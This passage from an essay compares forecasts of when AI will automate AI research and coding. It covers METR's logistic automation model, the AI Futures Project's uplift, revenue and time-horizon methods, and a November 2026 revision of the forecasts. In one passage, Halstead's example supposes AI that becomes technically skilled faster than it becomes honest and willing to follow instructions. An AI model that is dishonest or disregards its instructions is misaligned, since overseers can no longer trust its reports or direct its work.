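Kwa kept that assumption and removed nearly everything else. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has no time horizon, no separate research taste and no wider economy. Its two equations, with A for the share of AI research and development that AI can automate, are

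dS/dt = (L/(1 − A))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

ln(A/(1 − A)) = v × ln(CS/E₅₀)

In the first equation, S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so the equation divides L by 1 − A, the share of tasks that remains. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. In the second equation, CS is effective compute and E₅₀ is the level at which AI automates half of the work. The left side is the log odds, which rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The slope, v, replaces the required horizon and the gap used elsewhere.

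Kwa dropped the time horizon because he suspects nobody can define it well enough to say how superexponential its growth is. He thought even rough estimates of uplift, which measures AI's usefulness more directly, would give much tighter forecasts. A model with 33 parameters is also easier to overfit and harder to understand than one with 8.

He puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, and A in January 2026 between 25% and 50%. If A was 37.5%, reaching 99% takes between 3.3 and 9.3 OOMs. That would take 3 to 8.4 years at that month's growth rate of 1.1 OOMs a year, before allowing for AI's help or slower compute growth. The median of his simulations is in 2032.

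The choice of 99% matters too, because each tenfold cut in the work left for people takes about 1/v more OOMs on this curve. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 1.5 to 4.2 OOMs, a higher range than the rough 1 to 3 OOMs for today's gap between benchmarks and real work. The curve never reaches 100%, so an Automated Coder, strictly defined, never arrives on it. Kwa made this assumption to be conservative, and 99% automation would still transform AI research, but his date isn't a forecast of when a strictly defined Automated Coder will arrive.

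METR suggests several ways to measure v: repeating uplift studies over time, giving older models the work that people now give to newer ones, or counting what gets automated each year. It also suggests guessing how long real tasks are and using time horizons, perhaps with a correction for the difference between benchmarks and real work. A forecaster who chose this last method would be reintroducing the gap into the model in a different form.

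Kwa argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output.

### Checking the curve against past uplift

The two also disagreed about what existing uplift estimates can rule out. Kwa had written in his note that a proper test on past data was probably impossible because AI automated so little before 2025, but he offered a rough test in the discussion that followed. He took Lifland's median estimate of coding uplift at the start of 2026, which he understood to be 1.6, and assumed that AI had automated at most 20% of the work a year earlier. The 20% figure is plausible because developers in METR's early-2025 trial were slower with AI.

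By Amdahl's law, an uplift of 1.6 corresponds to automating 1 − 1/1.6 = 37.5% of the work. On that basis, the log odds of the automated share rose by 0.88 in a year, from ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 to ln(0.375/0.625) = −0.51. Over the same year, time horizons grew about eightfold and effective compute grew about 45-fold, or 1.65 orders of magnitude.

Kwa treated 95% automation of AI research as roughly equal to full automation of coding. The log odds of 95% are 2.94, so they had another 3.46 to rise, which takes 3.95 times the growth of that year:

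3.46/0.876 = 3.95

8^3.95 ≈ 3,700

The horizon would therefore have to grow about 3,700-fold. Kwa gave the resulting horizon as 14 years, which implies a horizon of about 7.6 hours at the start of 2026. That is a ninth of the 125 years that Lifland required. The comparison may even understate the shortfall, because Lifland's requirement is for an 80% horizon, and METR hadn't measured an 80% horizon of 7.6 hours even by May 2026. A shorter starting horizon would give a result well under 14 years.

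Kwa concluded that forecasters should already give less weight to dates in the late 2040s, even if the horizon trend is purely exponential. His calculation would put the milestone before about 2045.

Lifland replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or how it grows, and that he wasn't sure a logistic curve was the right shape. He accepted that forecasts based on uplift might be as precise as those based on time horizons, or slightly more precise, but not much more. He also corrected the starting figure from 1.6 to 1.8, because the website still showed an old value. The table repeats Kwa's calculation with this correction and a few other inputs, keeping the same starting horizon and growth rates.

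| Uplift, start of 2026 | Automated, start of 2025 | Horizon at 95% automation | OOMs still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 14 work-years | 6.5 |
| 1.8 | 20% | 1.1 work-years | 4.5 |
| 1.6 | 10% | 3 work-months | 3.4 |
| 1.4 | 20% | 100,000 work-years | 13.6 |
| 1.6 | 30% | 7 million work-years | 17 |

Lifland's small correction cuts the horizon from 14 years to about one. An uplift of 1.4 instead raises it to 100,000 years. These results support both men. If the uplift figures are right, Lifland's 125-year requirement was far too long, but the figures would have to be accurate to within about 10% for the calculation to be of much use. Both uplifts are also expressed as extra engineers rather than extra speed. An uplift of 1.8 means that AI is worth having 1.8 times as many software engineers, and the AI Futures Model takes the square root of that, 1.34, as the gain in speed. Survey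 answers about how much faster employees work would therefore have to be converted before they could be used in the formula.

Kwa thought the main remaining uncertainty was whether the logistic curve holds, meaning whether later stages of automation will be about as easy as early ones. Both agreed that they needed better data and that using uplift directly could plausibly be the better method by the end of 2026.

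### Extrapolating coding uplift

The AI Futures Project adopted uplift sooner than that. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways to set the effective-compute requirement, one from coding uplift and one from AI companies' revenue. It gave as reasons that the required horizon is unclear and the shape of the trend is disputed.

Their simplest uplift model has three parameters: uplift today (u₀), the time that uplift minus 1 takes to double (d), and uplift when the Automated Coder arrives (u*). If uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, the wait is

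d × log₂((u* − 1)/(u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. Uplift would then reach 20 after 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, in May 2028.

This is Kwa's curve in another form. By Amdahl's law, uplift is 1/(1 − A), so uplift minus 1 equals A/(1 − A), the odds in his second equation. An uplift of 20 corresponds to 95% automation, the end point of his backtest. The backtest implies a doubling time of 9.5 months, or 7 with Lifland's correction. At the January 2026 growth rate, Kwa's range for v implies 5 to 14 months, so Kokotajlo's estimate is at the fast end.

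The table changes one of Kokotajlo's medians at a time, starting from mid-August 2026.

| Change | Wait in months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | Sep 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | Nov 2027 |
| Doubling time is 9.5 months | 40 | Dec 2029 |
| Final uplift is 10 | 16 | Dec 2027 |
| Final uplift is 32 | 25 | Sep 2028 |
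| Final uplift is 100 | 33 | May 2029 |

Requiring an uplift of 100 instead of 20 delays the forecast by only a year. This is an advantage over time horizons, where forecasters' requirements have differed by a factor of 100 or more and the effect on the forecast depends on the trend's shape. The full AI Futures Model puts the final uplift at 32 in the median case. Lifland and colleagues expect the true figure to be a little lower, because the model doesn't account for using AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

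The current values are harder to defend. Kokotajlo's lower bound for today's uplift is 1.04, from METR's trial, and a survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026 gave 4. He also considered a private estimate of 1.7 by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. That estimate covers all AI research labour, so it should be lower than the figure for coding alone.

The doubling time depends heavily on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend in capability. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower.

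But the 1.25 was a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a different survey. Subtracting 1 also makes the result very sensitive to the earlier number. If uplift had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the corrected doubling time would be almost 5 months instead of 3.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran the survey or what a fourfold gain means, although the survey was nearly the only direct public evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

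Anthropic's own statements also conflict. Its system card for Mythos said that AI's effect on overall research progress was well short of a factor of 2. In July, METR guessed that overall progress would double when researchers' uplift reached about 3.5. If that guess is right, a true uplift of 4 would have more than doubled Anthropic's progress, so the survey probably overstated uplift or measured something else. Code output is no more reliable as a guide. METR points out that AI code may be more than twice as long as human code for the same purpose. It also notes that AI speeds people up most on minor code they would never otherwise have written, which may be worth only 5–20% as much as their usual work.

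### What the uplift method still has to assume

The full AI Futures Model can use the same uplift estimates in place of a required horizon. Its automation curve needs three settings: today's uplift, the curve's shape, and the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding. When using time horizons or revenue, the forecaster sets the third directly. When using uplift, the forecaster gives the current doubling time, and the model calculates the third setting from the slope. The uplift method has no natural place to add a gap, because anything that makes AI less useful than expected from its benchmark scores should already have lowered today's uplift.

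That is true only of the difficulties slowing programmers down today. The curve's shape captures the rest, because it determines whether a long tail of tasks remains after AI can do most of them. In a rough illustration using Amdahl's law, with Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 and doubling time of 5 months, AI can do all the coding after about 23 months if the curve has the default ceiling of 105%, and after about 34 months if the ceiling is 101%. At 1.65 OOMs a year, the difference is 1.5 OOMs, which is as large as many estimates of the gap. We can't tell from today's uplift data which ceiling is right.

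Brendan Halstead, one of the update's authors, gives an example of what might be in the tail. AI could become technically skilled faster than it becomes careful, honest and willing to follow its instructions. Shortfalls in these traits already limit uplift, so the trend partly accounts for them. But if these traits improve more slowly than technical skill and a company can't do without them, uplift growth will slow once the shortfalls become the main obstacle.

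### Revenue and the combined forecast

For the revenue method, the AI Futures Project fits an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, which is about a year of progress. The forecasters then guess how much the developer will be earning when it has an Automated Coder. They expect growth to slow soon and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

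Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely linked to coding ability. A company can earn more by moving chips from research to serving customers, by raising its profit margin, or by selling to people who don't write software. At the growth rates the forecasters use, a tenfold uncertainty in the required revenue makes the date uncertain by 14 to 17 months. The required revenue is a guess that has the same role as the required time horizon, but there is less reason to think that a particular value means AI can replace programmers.

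Each forecaster weights the three methods separately, and the model mixes the results. The forecasters give coding uplift the most weight because its value at the milestone is clearer and its trend should be closer to exponential than the time-horizon trend, although time horizons are easier to measure. After personal adjustments, the August forecasts for the Automated Coder were as follows:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
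|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 |
| Halstead | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 |
| Lifland | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 |

These dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's median had been mid-2028 in April. He barely adjusted the model's output, while Lifland moved his dates later for the same reasons as in December. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

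The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident in it. He says he guessed the parameters without working out what results they would give. The agreement is still weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. The same people chose all the inputs, Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters, and the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been biased towards their existing views. All three methods also use the same projections of compute and research staff, so an error in those projections would shift all three dates together.

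Kokotajlo also checked the date against the AI 2027 scenario. By the project's count, the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This method sets no explicit requirement, but it relies on the scenario's date for automated coding and therefore on whatever AI 2027 assumed about the remaining work.

### The November revision

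The forecasters changed their minds less than three months later, after METR released its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. METR estimated that progress was about twice its historical rate, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had caused a 1.7-fold speedup. Even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

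The new forecasts are mainly for a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, at which a company would rather keep its AI than a team of the world's best human researchers. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Lifland as saying his median had been about 2030. Lifland's new date is earlier than his August date for the Automated Coder, even though the new milestone is harder, since an AI that can replace the researchers can presumably do their coding too.

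The uplift trend may not have been far off. Kokotajlo's simple model starts from an uplift of 2 in August and reaches 2.5 in mid-November. If overall progress doubles at an uplift of 3.5, as METR guessed, a 1.7-fold speedup requires an uplift between 2.5 and 3. Kokotajlo's figure is for coding alone, where uplift should be higher than for research as a whole, so his forecast was probably still too low. But much of the surprise may have come from how much a given uplift speeds up progress, which none of the three methods for setting the coding requirement was designed to predict.

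Lifland and colleagues tried several new extrapolations, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date, a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, comes from keeping only the AI Futures Model simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May makes the date later, because the remaining runs tend to have slower growth. The filtered date deserves less trust than the others because it comes from a small and unusual fraction of the model's runs. Also, if the model was wrong for a reason that none of its parameters represents, selecting the runs that happen to match won't correct the error.

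The simplest of the new methods extends recent growth in research taste in a straight line until AI matches the best human researchers. This avoids asking what the last coding tasks require, but the forecaster must estimate how good AI's taste is today and how good it must become, and there is little evidence for either. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cited in August, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

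Others found the revision too strong. thezvi agreed with its direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report leaves out too much, since Anthropic withheld the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

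Naam finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Uplift can still rise for a while, as long as researchers can step in to correct the agents. But at an uplift of 20, people do about a twentieth of the work, which leaves them little time to step in. If the horizon on real work keeps growing slowly, uplift growth will have to slow before uplift reaches 20.
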